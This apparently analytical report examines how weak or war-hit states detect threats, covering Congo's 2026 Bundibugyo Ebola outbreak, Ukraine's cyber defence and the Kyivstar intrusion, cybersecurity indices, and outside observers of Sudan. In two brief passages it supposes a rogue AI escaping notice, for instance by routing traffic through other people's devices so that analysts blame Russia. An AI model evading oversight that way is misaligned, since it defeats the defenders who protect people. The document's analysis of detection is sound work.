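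*Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* (Akem and Oben, 2026) reconstructs the weeks before the declaration from official documents. Later investigations moved the outbreak's probable start about two months earlier. allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026) describes a study in which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention judged it plausible that the virus passed from an animal to a person in mid- to late February. Genetic sequencing also pointed to February.

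| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid- to late February | The virus probably infects the first person |
| 30 March | Fear is widespread in Mongbwalu, a mining area, after a series of deaths |
| 24 April | The earliest patient in the official record, a health worker, develops symptoms |
| 5 May | Social media users report unexplained deaths, and WHO receives an alert |
| 8 May | Provincial authorities receive an official alert |
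| 14 May | The national laboratory in Kinshasa detects a type of Ebola virus other than Zaire |
| 15 May | The laboratory identifies Bundibugyo, and the government declares an outbreak |

The official alert came 14 days after the health worker's symptoms began and between 69 and 82 days after the outbreak's probable start in February. Most of the studies of detection delay count from the first patient investigators identified, so they would have recorded a delay of 14 days. Some of the other delays they report may be too short for the same reason.

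People in Mongbwalu knew something was wrong long before the authorities did. The Red Cross later reported that residents had been frightened since 30 March, 39 days before the official alert. Médecins Sans Frontières counted at least 55 deaths since the beginning of April, according to allAfrica's *Conflicts Can Spread Infectious Diseases While Making Outbreaks Harder to Detect* (2026). Ebola may not have caused all of these deaths, but that many would have justified an investigation whatever the cause.

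Doctors attributed some early cases to malaria and typhoid, according to *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (Bagalwa and Banchereau, 2026). When health workers did suspect Ebola, a provincial laboratory tested 20 samples with the standard Ebola kit, and all were negative, according to WHO's first notice on the outbreak (WHO, 2026). The kit worked correctly, but the results were misleading because it detects only the Zaire species, as *Known pathogen, unprepared system* explains. Other early tests ruled out cholera, malaria, plague, mpox and several other familiar diseases.

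Scientists had known about Bundibugyo virus since 2007, and it had caused an outbreak in Congo in 2012, but it was still new to a provincial laboratory that had no test for it. The laboratory in Kinshasa identified the virus within a day of its first positive result, and the government declared the outbreak the same day. Most of the delay came earlier, when the people who had the evidence could not recognise it.

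The conflict explains only part of the late detection. According to WHO's first notice, fighting restricted the movement of surveillance teams and made it harder to transport samples safely. But doctors in a peaceful province might also have mistaken the disease for malaria, and the same kit would have given the same negative result there. *The cost of blind spots* argues that closing the US aid agency USAID in 2025 weakened outbreak detection, citing this epidemic as an example. That may be true, but similar failures occurred long before the closure. In Angola, hospital staff worried about an unusual illness in October 2004, and the first samples tested negative for viruses of this kind. A laboratory confirmed Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, only in March 2005. Investigators then traced 102 cases back as far as October 2003.

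### Outbreaks that nobody detected

An outbreak that nobody notices has no detection date, so these medians leave it out. Suppose a country has ten outbreaks, detects five of them after 5 days each, and misses the rest. Its recorded median is 5 days. If better surveillance also finds the other five, after 60 days each, the median rises to 32.5 days and looks much worse, even though the country now detects twice as many outbreaks.

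Some outbreaks go unnoticed. Investigators looking into the malaria outbreak in Bamian learned of a similar one two or three years earlier that nobody had detected. Polio provides better evidence, because the virus accumulates genetic changes at a fairly steady rate, which lets scientists estimate how long it has been spreading. Bruckner and Checchi cite analyses showing that the virus had circulated undetected for a year or more in several fragile states, even though countries watch for polio more closely than for most diseases.

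Six countries in the African region, including Eritrea and Guinea-Bissau, reported no outbreak that began between 2017 and 2019. Small countries may have had none by chance, but they would have the same record if they had missed every outbreak. Ratnayake and colleagues warn that cholera outbreaks in violent areas may have gone undetected unless they reached a city or became overwhelming.

Missing outbreaks can bias the figures in either direction. A clinic that contains a small outbreak within days may never publish a report, which would make the average delay look longer than it is. Bruckner and Checchi found it hard to tell which bias was larger in the published reports they used. Only one of the 58 reports came from a national government, so the data also depend on where foreign organisations were working.

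### What applies to other new threats

Laboratories that report a negative result should state what the test can detect. An official who reads only "negative" may close a case that should go to a better-equipped laboratory or a foreign response team. In the first known Bundibugyo outbreak, in Uganda in 2007, tests for specific known viruses at first found nothing, and broader tests detected an Ebola infection, according to *Whole-Genome Sequencing for High-Consequence Emerging RNA Viruses*.

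Informal reports are valuable because people can notice that something is wrong before anyone knows what it is. They also need little equipment, so a state that has lost its laboratories can still collect them. But each report takes staff time to check, and a small team could spend all its time on false alarms. In Cameroon in 2016, two cholera alarms turned out to be food poisoning and rotavirus. In Congo, investigators had checked 98 of the 118 alerts by 27 May 2026 and judged only about half of the 98 to be consistent with Ebola. Rumours also depend on visible harm, so a quiet computer intrusion, or a rogue AI that had not yet hurt anyone, would not alarm neighbours the way an illness does.

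A state can more easily tell a lack of cases from a lack of reporting if it requires offices to report even when they have seen nothing. In May 2026, WHO advised Congo's neighbours to adopt this practice, called "zero reporting". Clinic staff who write "no unexplained deaths this week" have at least considered the question, whereas a missing report may mean only that the phone network is down. Staff can still write zero without looking, so a ministry would also need to test the system, for example by asking a few clinics to send a practice alert and counting how many arrive. The same test would work for customs posts or network operators. In Darfur, it would have given the ministry a rough idea of how much to trust five months without a reported unusual event.

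## Ukraine's cyber defence during the war

Ukraine is the main test of whether war destroys a state's ability to detect threats. Russian hackers have attacked its networks since 2014, and Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022. Yet its national computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, has kept working and records more incidents every year. Sudan, by contrast, lost most of the websites under its national domain within about two months after its war began. But Ukraine failed to notice intruders who spent more than half a year inside its largest mobile phone company.

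### Why the incident count keeps rising

CERT-UA handled about 2,200 incidents in 2022. 112.ua's *Cyber Threats in Ukraine* gives the totals for 2023 and 2024, dev.ua's *In 2025, the number of hostile cyberattacks increased by 37%* gives the 2025 total, and Компьютерное Обозрение's *На 10% зросла кількість опрацьованих CERT-UA кіберінцидентів в першому півріччі* (2026) gives the latest figure.

| Period | Incidents | Change from a year earlier |
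|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 2,200 | |
| 2023 | 2,541 | about +16% |
| 2024 | 4,315 | +70% |
| 2025 | 5,927 | +37% |
| First half of 2026 | 3,309 | +10% |

The count fell once, from 3,018 in the first half of 2025 to 2,909 in the second. *Cyber Threats*, a report by SSSCIP, the agency that runs CERT-UA, suggested that Ukrainian organisations might be adapting. Six months later the count reached a new high.

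An incident count combines the number of attacks with the defenders' ability to see them:

recorded incidents = attacks × share of attacks that CERT-UA learns of

Between 2023 and 2025, CERT-UA's count grew 2.33-fold. If CERT-UA learned of the same share of attacks in both years, attacks rose by 133 percent. If attacks rose by only 50 percent, the share it learned of must have grown by a factor of about 1.56, for example from 40 to 62 percent. Attacks could have stayed level only if CERT-UA missed at least 57 percent of them in 2023.

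Both the number of attacks and the state's ability to detect them probably rose. The State Cyber Protection Centre's *Vulnerability Detection and Cyber Incident/Cyber Attack Response System* reports that 24 more organisations received network sensors in 2025 and that the state now monitors more than 46,500 computers and servers. A 2025 law also requires system owners to report all incidents to a response team, which could raise the number of recorded incidents even if attacks did not increase. *Ukraine is third in world for cyberattacks after US and Israel* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Microsoft's 2026 ranking, which counts only the attacks Microsoft detects, places Ukraine third, behind the United States and Israel.

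Two other Ukrainian bodies report falling numbers. The Security Service of Ukraine (SSU), the domestic intelligence agency, said it had thwarted more than 4,500 major attacks in 2023 (Balmforth, *Russian hackers were inside Ukraine telecoms giant for months*, 2024). For 2025 it claimed just over 3,000 (ArmyInform, *In 2025, SSU Cyber Specialists Repelled More Than 3,000 Enemy Cyberattacks*, 2026). The State Cyber Protection Centre, which runs the sensors, confirmed 535 incidents in the first half of 2025 (UNN, *Over 500 cyber incidents targeting government and defense structures detected in Ukraine*). Its figure for the first half of 2026 was 248 (Компьютерное Обозрение, *Державний центр кіберзахисту в першому півріччі опрацював 248 кіберінцидентів*, 2026).

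The SSU and CERT-UA watch different networks and define an incident differently. In 2025 the SSU counted 3,010 critical incidents and attacks that it had stopped, while CERT-UA recorded one critical incident. Cyber units in the armed forces handle many military incidents themselves, so CERT-UA's figures understate attacks on the army.

Critical and high-severity incidents recorded by CERT-UA fell from 59 in 2024 to 12 in 2025, according to *Огляд національної системи кібербезпеки України 2025*, an official review by the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine. *War in Ukraine’s cyberspace*, by RIA, Estonia's cyber authority, calls 2025 the first year of the full-scale war without a cyberattack of major societal impact. But the official review also describes Russian groups turning from destruction to long-term spying, which is harder to notice. Severe incidents may have become rarer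 partly because the attackers wanted to stay hidden, and undetected intrusions are not counted.

### Practice, foreign clouds and foreign money

By 2022 Ukrainian engineers had eight years of practice defending against cyberattacks. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity in parts of western Ukraine, and in 2017 the destructive program NotPetya spread around the world from Ukrainian accounting software. These attacks gave officials good reason to plan for worse ones.

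On 17 February 2022, a week before the invasion, parliament changed a law that had kept government data out of public clouds. Ministries could then copy their records to data centres abroad, with the help of foreign technology companies. The change came just in time, since an early Russian missile strike hit a government data centre. Storing copies abroad protects them from missiles but much less from hackers, since an intruder with an administrator's password may be able to delete a copy there as easily as one in Ukraine.

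Ukrainian defenders also share threat intelligence with each other and with organisations in the EU and NATO. The central bank's exchange platform, for example, connects 60 banks and sent 340 notices in 2025. A bank that is attacked can therefore warn the other 59, but only if somebody there recognises the attack.

Foreign governments have paid for much of Ukraine's cyber defence equipment and training. The Tallinn Mechanism, a group of donor countries that began work in December 2023, raised more than €61 million in 2025. Foreign budget support has also helped the state pay civilian salaries while it spends most of its own revenue on defence. Those salaries are too low to compete with private companies, but they have kept more of their value than state salaries in Lebanon, which lost nearly all of it.

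### Kyivstar, the state registries and the railway

At about 5 a.m. on 12 December 2023, hackers began destroying the core of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and cut off some 24 million users. Some cash machines stopped working, and air-raid sirens malfunctioned in some regions. Illia Vitiuk, then head of the SSU's cyber department, told Balmforth that the hackers had been inside since at least May and had probably had full access since at least November. The detection delay was therefore at least 195 days, counting from 31 May. The median delays for disease outbreaks in weak states were 5 to 29 days, but hackers, unlike viruses, deliberately avoid detection.

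Vitiuk pointed out that Kyivstar was a wealthy company that had invested heavily in security. He was fairly sure that the attackers were Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence. About a year earlier, Sandworm had broken into another Ukrainian telecom operator, and the SSU caught it because the SSU was itself inside Russian systems. Ukraine therefore had a way to detect Sandworm without relying on the victim to notice, but this did not prevent the attack on Kyivstar.

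The response was much better than the detection. An SSU team went to Kyivstar's offices immediately, and the company had fully restored its services by 20 December. The attackers tried several more times to disrupt the network. According to the SSU, a longer outage could have overloaded the other operators.

| Target | Start of disruption | How long intruders had been inside | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
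| Kyivstar | 12 December 2023 | At least 195 days | 8 days |
| Justice Ministry registries | 19 December 2024 | Unclear | About a month |
| Ukrainian Railways | 23 March 2025 | Unclear | About 89 hours for basic online services, 46 days in full |

The Justice Ministry's registries include records of property, companies, births and marriages. While they were down, notaries and officials could not do much of their ordinary work. The state also lost a way to check who people were and what they owned, which can make it harder to detect threats outside computer networks.

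The railway coped better. Its website and app failed and passengers queued for paper tickets, but the trains kept running. Before the company relied on its backups again, CERT-UA and the SSU searched them for hidden malicious code. Such checks take time, but restoring an infected backup could let the intruders back in. SSSCIP describes attackers returning to networks they had already breached, and sometimes succeeding because the victim had restored its services without fixing the original weakness. A short recovery time can therefore mean that the victim skipped checks or repairs.

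One Ukrainian bank recovered none of its data. In 2025 attackers overwrote its files with the letters "zov", a Russian pro-war slogan, and damaged every backup.

### Lost leaders, staff and American aid

On 20 November 2023 the government dismissed the head of SSSCIP and one of his deputies. Anti-corruption investigators suspected officials of embezzling money through software purchases, and both men denied wrongdoing. Kyivstar's network went down 22 days later. The dismissals may have complicated the response, but they cannot explain why nobody had found the intruders in the preceding months. The case also shows that Ukraine's anti-corruption bodies could still detect and investigate suspected corruption among senior security officials during the war.

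Staff shortages are a more lasting problem. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine describes a constant loss of experienced specialists to private and international employers. Estimates of the national shortage range from a few thousand people to 100,000, and Ukraine, like Lebanon, lacks reliable figures.

Mobilisation has shifted skills from private companies to the state as well as removing them. Specialists from private companies have joined the security and defence services, and the council says this has greatly strengthened the national system. But the rules for assigning mobilised specialists to work in their own field remain unsettled, so a power company could lose its network engineer without any cyber unit gaining one. Universities have lost lecturers to mobilisation, and lecturers and students to emigration. They still trained 3,541 cybersecurity specialists in 2025,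 although practical work made up no more than 30 percent of the average degree programme.

The shortages matter most outside Kyiv. Local authorities accounted for 2,115 of CERT-UA's incidents in 2025, or 36 percent, up from 32 percent the year before. In a survey of 317 officials and military experts, respondents in regional government rated the consequences of cyberattacks much lower than other respondents did. The council attributes this to poor awareness of the risks. Respondents in regional government may also have experienced milder attacks or failed to notice the serious ones.

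The United States had been the main donor to Ukraine's cyber defence, but in 2025 it reduced its aid and closed USAID, which had provided some of that aid. Europe, Canada and others took over part of the work. The council's own review, for example, uses a method developed by a USAID project but was produced with Italian support. Severe incidents fell in the year of the cuts, but the cuts may still have done harm, because equipment and training already paid for can remain useful for years and the attackers had also changed their tactics.

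### Advantages that Lebanon, Sudan and Yemen lacked

Ukraine went into the full-scale invasion with a working tax system and then received large amounts of foreign aid, so its record does not show that a state with few resources can keep detecting threats through a war. Lebanon's state, by contrast, had little revenue, and foreign donors supported its soldiers' pay much more than its civil servants' pay.

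Ukraine also has one internationally recognised government, which controls the main networks in the territory it holds. CERT-UA can warn a ministry or a power station without going through a rival authority, and a foreign expert with a warning knows whom to contact. Yemen's recognised government, by contrast, depends on a network that its enemy runs. But as Lebanon shows, having a single government is not enough to ensure effective cyber defence.

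Ukraine's allies have their own reasons to help, because Russian groups also attack European countries. A malware sample from Kyiv can help protect a hospital in Poland. Foreign defenders may learn just as much from an intrusion in Sudan, but fewer of them expect to face the same attacker.

Ukraine's fourth advantage was that it expected its enemy. Officials knew roughly which groups would attack and which systems they would target, and had time to prepare. The danger at Beirut's port was well understood, but there was no adversary to focus anyone's attention on it.

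Ukraine had all four advantages, so its experience cannot show how well it would have done without one of them. A poorer state could still use some of its measures. Sudan's education authorities saved their exam results by copying them to the cloud, which required neither allies nor a large budget. But a government has to make such copies before it loses the building where the data is stored.

### Whether preparing for Russia helps against an unfamiliar attacker

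Many defences work whoever the attacker is. A clean backup can restore files after a Russian attack or a criminal one, and a sensor may record strange traffic even if nobody knows its source. Of the 730 incidents that the State Cyber Protection Centre reported in 2025, 339 were linked to known groups. The other 391 show that the system records incidents without first identifying the attacker, though they were not necessarily new threats, since common criminal software can also be hard to trace.

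SSSCIP describes a case in which defenders found something they had not been looking for. After an attack on an important facility, investigators changed the passwords and watched for attempts to use the old ones. The attempts came from internet addresses inside Ukraine, which led the investigators to compromised network devices that Sandworm was using to disguise its location. They found these devices by watching behaviour rather than checking addresses against a list of known malicious ones.

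Ukraine has also noticed changes in its enemy's methods. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine reports that the Russian group APT28 has used malicious software in which a language model writes code during the attack, which makes the software hard for traditional tools to recognise. It also reports dozens of incidents attributed to a new attacker, North Korea, some of which showed signs of cooperation with Russian groups. These cases are encouraging, but both threats had some connection to attackers Ukraine already knew.

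Even so, defenders can be slow to recognise a new threat. In the first half of 2025, CERT-UA treated one attack on a mail server as a single incident. It began tracking the attackers as a separate group only after similar activity peaked in the second half of the year.

Expecting Russia can also lead analysts to the wrong explanation. Suppose that 95 percent of intrusions come from known Russian groups and 5 percent from an unfamiliar attacker. An odd trace appears in 30 percent of the Russian intrusions and 90 percent of the others. When analysts find this trace, the chance that the attacker is unfamiliar is

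(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 14%

With these invented numbers, an analyst who blames Russia whenever the trace appears will be right 86 percent of the time but will always miss the unfamiliar attacker. Doctors in eastern Congo similarly mistook early Ebola cases for malaria.

The organisation of Ukraine's cyber defence may reinforce this habit. Eight of the ten main bodies responsible for it are military or law enforcement agencies, which the council considers an advantage against Russia. Their analysts also have limited time. The State Cyber Protection Centre processed about 17,300 security events in 2025 to find 730 incidents, or about 24 events for each incident. If analysts start with events that resemble Russian attacks, they may get to the strangest ones last.

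Attackers also exploit trust in Ukraine's cyber defenders. Internetua's *Кібератаки хакерів на українців зосередилися на чотирьох напрямках* (2026) describes fake CERT-UA websites offering a "security update" that gives attackers remote access to the victim's device. Someone who has learned to distrust such messages might ignore a real warning about a new threat.

Misidentifying the attacker does little harm when the same response works against any of them. Changing a stolen password, for example, locks out the intruder whether it is a criminal, a Russian spy or a rogue AI. The mistake matters more when defenders have to work out where the intruder will go next. If a rogue AI used stolen passwords and routed its traffic through other people's devices, Ukrainian analysts might well detect it, attribute it to Russia and search the places where Russian hackers usually hide.

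## What fragility and cybersecurity indices measure

Fragility indices rate the risks a country faces and its ability to cope with them. Cybersecurity indices mostly record whether a government has passed certain laws, adopted a strategy and set up certain bodies. Neither kind measures how quickly a state would notice a new threat, so the scores are a limited guide to how Ukraine's defences compare with those of Lebanon or Sudan.

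### How the indices are built

The Fund for Peace's *FSI 2024 Report* (2024) ranks countries by their total score on the Fragile States Index. The Fund rates each country from 0 to 10 on 12 indicators, including public services, refugees and brain drain, and adds up the ratings, so the worst possible score is 120. Its analysts base the ratings on news coverage, statistics and their own judgement.

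OECD's *Methodological notes* explain how the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, measures fragility. It sorts 56 indicators from independent sources into six dimensions, such as security and politics. It then uses principal components analysis to merge overlapping indicators into a few broader ones, and groups countries with similar profiles. Of the 177 countries and territories in OECD's *The state of fragility in 2025* (2025), 43 had high fragility and another 18 extreme fragility.

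The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, runs the broadest cybersecurity index. ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024) covers 194 countries. It divides 82 scored questions into five pillars: legal, technical, organisational, capacity development (such as training and public awareness) and cooperation. A contact chosen by the government answers yes, partly or no, and supplies a document, link or photograph as evidence. A yes earns 1, a partial answer 0.5 and a no 0. Each pillar is worth up to 20 points:

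pillar score = 20 × (w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ)

Here q is the mark for each answer and w is its weight, and the weights in a pillar add up to 1. ITU adds the five pillar scores and sorts countries into tiers. Tier 1 starts at 95 points, Tier 2 at 85, Tier 3 at 55 and Tier 4 at 20, and lower scores fall in Tier 5. The weights are averages of what 140 experts recommended, about 90 percent of them from governments, according to ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024 Frequently Asked Questions* (2024).

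The e-Governance Academy in Estonia runs the National Cyber Security Index (NCSI). A country can earn one to three points for each of 49 indicators, such as a law, a specialised unit or an exercise, and its score is the percentage of available points it earns. Government officials, outside contributors or the academy's own staff can supply the evidence, and at least two experts review it. All the evidence is public, so outsiders can check an NCSI score much more easily than one from ITU, which keeps what governments send it confidential.

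Because ITU adds up the pillars, a high score on one can offset a low score on another. But a threat gets through the detection chain if any step fails. An index that averaged the success rates of the chain's five steps would give a score of 60 both to a country with 60 percent at every step and to one with 75 percent at four steps and zero at the fifth. The first country would stop about 8 percent of threats and the second would stop none.

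### Six countries side by side

| Country | ITU tier in 2024 | ITU score range | In the revised NCSI by April 2024 | Condition of the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 3 | 55–85 | Yes | At war, with a working national response team |
| Libya | 3 | 55–85 | Yes | Two rival administrations |
| Lebanon | 4 | 20–55 | No | One government, short of specialists |
| Sudan | 4 | 20–55 | No | Lost government data centres in 2023 |
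| Yemen | 5 | 0–20 | No | Main network run by the recognised government's enemy |
| Afghanistan | 5 | 0–20 | No | Taken over by the Taliban in 2021 |

Ukraine and Libya are both in Tier 3, even though Ukraine's cyber defence has held up through years of Russian attacks. One reason is that the tier is 30 points wide, so their scores may be far apart. Another is that some of Ukraine's strengths are hard to document. *Ukraine's Cyber Defence Evolution* (2026), published by the NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE, notes that Ukraine admitted in its 2021 strategy that it had no effective model for working with private companies. The war forced the government and companies to improvise one. A phone call between an official and an engineer at a cloud company can save a ministry's data, but it produces no treaty or decree to upload as evidence.

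Some small, peaceful states also score badly. Liechtenstein and San Marino are in Tier 4 with Sudan, and the Vatican is in Tier 5 with Yemen and Afghanistan. The three small states may lack their own agencies because they can rely on their neighbours, which is a different problem from losing a data centre to a militia.

Fragility indices rank the countries differently because they count the burdens of war. The Fund for Peace's *Fragile States Index Analysis* reports that Ukraine scored 68.6 before the full-scale invasion and higher, meaning worse, afterwards. Millions of refugees are a good reason to call a country more fragile, but they do not show that its cybersecurity response team has become worse at finding intruders. OECD's *States of Fragility 2025* puts Sudan, Yemen and Afghanistan in its extreme class, while ITU places Sudan a tier above the other two. This may be because Sudan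 has more cybersecurity laws or because ITU received more evidence from it.

### Laws that outlast the staff

A law stays in force after the people who applied it have left, and Lebanon's scores show how much this matters. Credit Libanais lists its results for each ITU pillar in 2024:

| Pillar | Lebanon's score out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Legal | 12.08 |
| Organisational | 10.52 |
| Capacity development | 5.02 |
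| Cooperation | 3.36 |
| Technical | 1.39 |

Lebanon's total is 32.37, and 70 percent of it comes from the legal and organisational pillars. If the country lost every technical measure it has, including any working response team, its total would fall only to 30.98. If it also scored zero on training and cooperation, it would still have 22.6 points and stay in Tier 4.

The organisational pillar awards points for having a national strategy. The Government of Lebanon's *Lebanon National Cyber Security Strategy* dates from June 2019, four months before the banks closed. It probably helps explain why Lebanon still scored over half the available organisational points five years later, after pay had collapsed and many specialists had left. The weakness shows in Lebanon's very low technical score of 1.39, but anyone who looks only at the tier will miss it.

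ITU's index records whether a measure exists, not how good it is or how a government applies it. ITU's FAQ lists "a country that scores high is more cybersecure" as a misreading of the index. The Inter-American Development Bank's *2025 Cybersecurity Report* (2026) found that most countries in Latin America and the Caribbean now have a cybersecurity strategy, but only 13 have what they need to carry theirs out effectively.

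The NCSI has the same bias towards documents. Lani's *Building cyber resilience* reports that the 154 countries in the index average 76.6 percent on protecting personal data, where a law and a supervisory authority are enough for full marks. They average only 31.82 percent on crisis management, which also requires exercises, a plan and a way to call up reserves. Exercises account for three of the 49 indicators and 7 of the 120 available points. A country earns those points for holding or joining an exercise, regardless of how its team performs.

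Ukraine's entry in the National Cyber Security Index (NCSI) from 29 November 2023 gives it 97 of 120 points, or 81 percent (e-Governance Academy, 2023). Ukraine got full marks for cybersecurity policy and military cyber defence, but none for an official tool for reporting incidents, although CERT-UA was handling thousands of incidents a year. At the time, Russian hackers were already inside the network of the phone company Kyivstar, which they wrecked 13 days later. The attack doesn't make the score wrong, because the NCSI assesses the central government rather than private companies, but it shows that Ukraine could score 81 percent and still miss the most damaging intrusion of the year.

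Governments also have a reason to produce documents that raise their scores. Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council quoted a speaker promoting a new cyber hygiene strategy, who expected that adopting it "will give us additional points" in the NCSI. Lebanon's strategy lists a continued poor standing in ITU's index among the dangers of doing nothing. A government that wants a better score may still do useful things. The Ukrainian plan, for example, includes training for most civil servants. But a government can earn points sooner and more cheaply by adopting a strategy than by training people.

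Self-reporting is common in rich countries too. The *EU Cybersecurity Index* (2024), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gets most of its data from national authorities. Officials can understate as well as exaggerate. ITU's staff found that many countries had joined international agreements that their own contacts did not know about. Uncorrected, these mistakes would have lowered the countries' scores. They also suggest that governments do not always know their own arrangements well.

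### What COVID-19 showed about preparedness scores

The COVID-19 pandemic tested a similar index, the Global Health Security Index, which scores 195 countries from 0 to 100. It covers how well they prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, as well as their health systems, compliance with international norms and wider risks such as political instability. Researchers answer its questions mainly from public documents and average the results. In the first edition, published in October 2019, the United States came first with 83.5 points and Britain second with 77.9. The United States later reported more than 1.1 million COVID-19 deaths, the most of any country.

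Early comparisons across countries found that higher scores were not associated with fewer reported deaths, and in some comparisons higher-scoring countries reported more. This is partly because high-scoring countries tend to have older populations and to count their dead more completely. The index's developers replied that it measures the tools a country has and cannot predict whether its leaders will use them. Later work involving members of the index's team used estimates of excess deaths, adjusted for age, and found that higher scores were associated with lower mortality.

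The developers' reply is reasonable and matches Hanson and Sigman's distinction between lacking a power and choosing not to use it. But it also implies that a high score is a poor guide to what a government will do in an emergency. Cybersecurity indices are even harder to test, because no single attack has struck nearly every country at once, and counts of reported incidents partly depend on how well countries detect them.

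### Missing answers and old answers

For the 2024 index, 172 of 194 countries named a contact and 152 returned the questionnaire, leaving 42 that did not. ITU staff searched public sources for the missing answers and sent the results to each government to correct. If a government did not reply, ITU used its own draft. Questions without supporting evidence scored zero.

A very low score can therefore mean that a country has few defences or that nobody was available to describe them. Suppose a country has measures worth 50 points, but ITU's staff can find online evidence for only 15 points' worth. It scores 15 and is placed in Tier 5, the same tier as a country with almost no measures. War makes this more likely by taking government websites offline, as it did in Sudan.

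When the e-Governance Academy revised the NCSI's method in 2023, it had to reassess every country with help from local contributors. By April 2024, its updates listed Ukraine and Libya as reassessed, but not Lebanon, Sudan, Yemen or Afghanistan. Leaving a country out is more honest than giving it a zero for not responding, but it inflates the global average if the missing countries are the weakest.

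Scores also go out of date. ITU began asking for contacts in March 2023, the month before war broke out in Khartoum. It is collecting answers for the next edition from August to December 2026 and plans to publish in late 2027, according to ITU's *Invitation to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index* (2026). Each government will have two weeks to respond to ITU's checks on its answers, which is two working days for a ministry that opens one day a week, as many did in Lebanon.

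ITU accepts evidence about a country only from that country's own contact, which creates another problem where there are rival governments. In Yemen, an official in Aden could answer ITU's questions about a network that engineers in Sanaa run, and nobody in Sanaa could correct the answers.

### Measuring performance instead

A better way to measure a state's ability to detect threats would be to give it something to detect and time its response. None of the following measures would fully replace the indices, but each would show something that a list of laws cannot.

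| Measure | What it would show | Whether it could work during a war |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless test reports | Whether a warning reaches someone who acts on it | Yes, if email or phones work |
| Timed drills | How long a team takes to recognise, report and decide | Partly, if staff can join remotely |
| Detection delay in past incidents | How late the state learned of real events | Partly, because records may be lost |
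| Staff at work compared with posts | Which skills are missing | Partly, by calling people directly |
| Scans of public networks from abroad | Which defences are actually in use | Yes |

Test reports come closest to measuring how a state handles novel threats. An outside organisation could agree with the head of a national response team to send 40 harmless reports over a year, without telling the staff when. Half would describe a familiar attack and half something that fits no category. Suppose the team follows up 16 of the 20 familiar reports and 6 of the 20 others. The 95 percent confidence intervals would be about 58 to 92 percent and 15 to 52 percent, so even a test this small would reveal a large gap. The main drawback is that busy staff would spend time on false alarms, which is a good reason to keep the number of reports low.

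Measuring detection through drills would take less new effort, because ITU's regional exercises already drew teams from 140 countries in 2023. The organisers could record how long each team took and whether it found the problem. Publishing times by country might discourage weak teams from coming, but ITU could give each team its result privately and publish only the averages. However, the weakest states are the least likely to send a team.

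A measure of detection delay would miss intrusions that nobody finds, just as it misses undetected outbreaks. Staffing figures can be false, as Afghanistan's payroll was, so counting the people who answer the phone would be safer than counting names on a list. Publishing a list of empty security posts would help attackers, so governments at war would have good reason to share it only with trusted partners.

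Technical scans need no cooperation from the government, so scores based on them could be updated even if ministries stopped working. The Internet Society's *Internet Resilience Index* uses such measurements to score countries on DNSSEC, a system of digital signatures that protects the lookup of website addresses against forgery. Lebanon scores 100 for adoption, because its national domain uses DNSSEC, but only 18 for how well DNSSEC protects the lookups that people actually make.

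## Outside observers of collapsed states

When a government can no longer watch its own territory, outsiders may still be able to. Analysts study satellite images, engineers test the country's internet connections from abroad, and aid workers treat patients there.

| Observer | What they can detect | Usual speed | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite analysts | Fires, craters, graves, vehicles, crowds | A day to several weeks | Anything indoors or under cloud; who gave the orders |
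| Open-source investigators | Events in public videos, posts and records | Hours to weeks | Events that nobody filmed or posted |
| Internet outage monitors | Networks that stop carrying traffic | Minutes to hours | The cause; intrusions that leave the network running |
| Scanners of exposed computers | Servers that answer from the public internet, often with their software version | Days | Machines behind a firewall; intruders with stolen passwords |
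| Aid agencies | Illness, hunger and displacement | Days to months | Places they cannot enter |
| Foreign response teams | The cause of an outbreak or intrusion | Weeks to months, usually after an invitation | Whatever the host does not show them |

These speeds are rough guides, and even a fast observer may not know the cause of an event. On 16 April 2023, the second day of Sudan's war, the telecommunications regulator ordered the phone company MTN to shut down its internet service, then reportedly reversed the order within hours. Most measurement tools showed no disruption, according to AFEX's *Conflict in Sudan Affecting Digital Communications and Critical Services Delivery*. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had recorded a drop in traffic the day before, which the order cannot have caused. When MTN's network failed in May, the monitoring project IODA confirmed the outage,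 but the explanation came from MTN, which had lost mains power and could not get fuel to its generators.

Internet scanners send a short message to millions of addresses and record the replies. This lets someone in Europe find an outdated mail server in Khartoum or look for servers running AI models. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit, sends such findings to national response teams free of charge, but the findings help only if somebody reads them and repairs the server.

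Aid workers are more likely than satellite analysts to come across something nobody was looking for, like the visiting vaccination officer who noticed a measles outbreak in Chad. Satellite analysts usually have to decide in advance where to look.

### What Yale's analysts saw in El Fasher

The Humanitarian Research Lab at Yale University identified El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur, as a likely target of the Rapid Support Forces (RSF) more than two years before the RSF captured it. The lab began working on Sudan's war in May 2023 for a US State Department programme called the Conflict Observatory. By July it had documented RSF killings of Masalit civilians in West Darfur. From the pattern of arson attacks, it concluded that the RSF would probably try to surround El Fasher and would kill Fur and Zaghawa civilians if it captured the city. As many as 1.5 million people were living or sheltering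 in the area.

Raymond, the lab's director, describes these warnings in *Written Testimony* (2026), submitted to a British parliamentary committee. At a private briefing for the UN Security Council in July 2023, British diplomats asked Raymond what could prevent a massacre. Raymond proposed moving a rapid reaction brigade of peacekeepers from South Sudan before the rainy season ended and the roads became passable about four months later. The force would have needed a new mandate, aircraft, field hospitals and an agreement with Sudan's government. Raymond admitted that the Council was unlikely to send it.

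On 16 April 2024 the lab reported that arson had hit nine villages west of El Fasher and that the siege had begun. It published nearly 70 reports during the siege and briefed British officials more than two dozen times from July 2023 on. In September 2025 it warned that civilians had "no safety in staying and no possibility of escape", as allAfrica's *Sudan* (2025) reports. Its analysts had confirmed more than 50 shelling incidents in one camp in 12 days and counted 190 new graves in a cemetery in less than six weeks.

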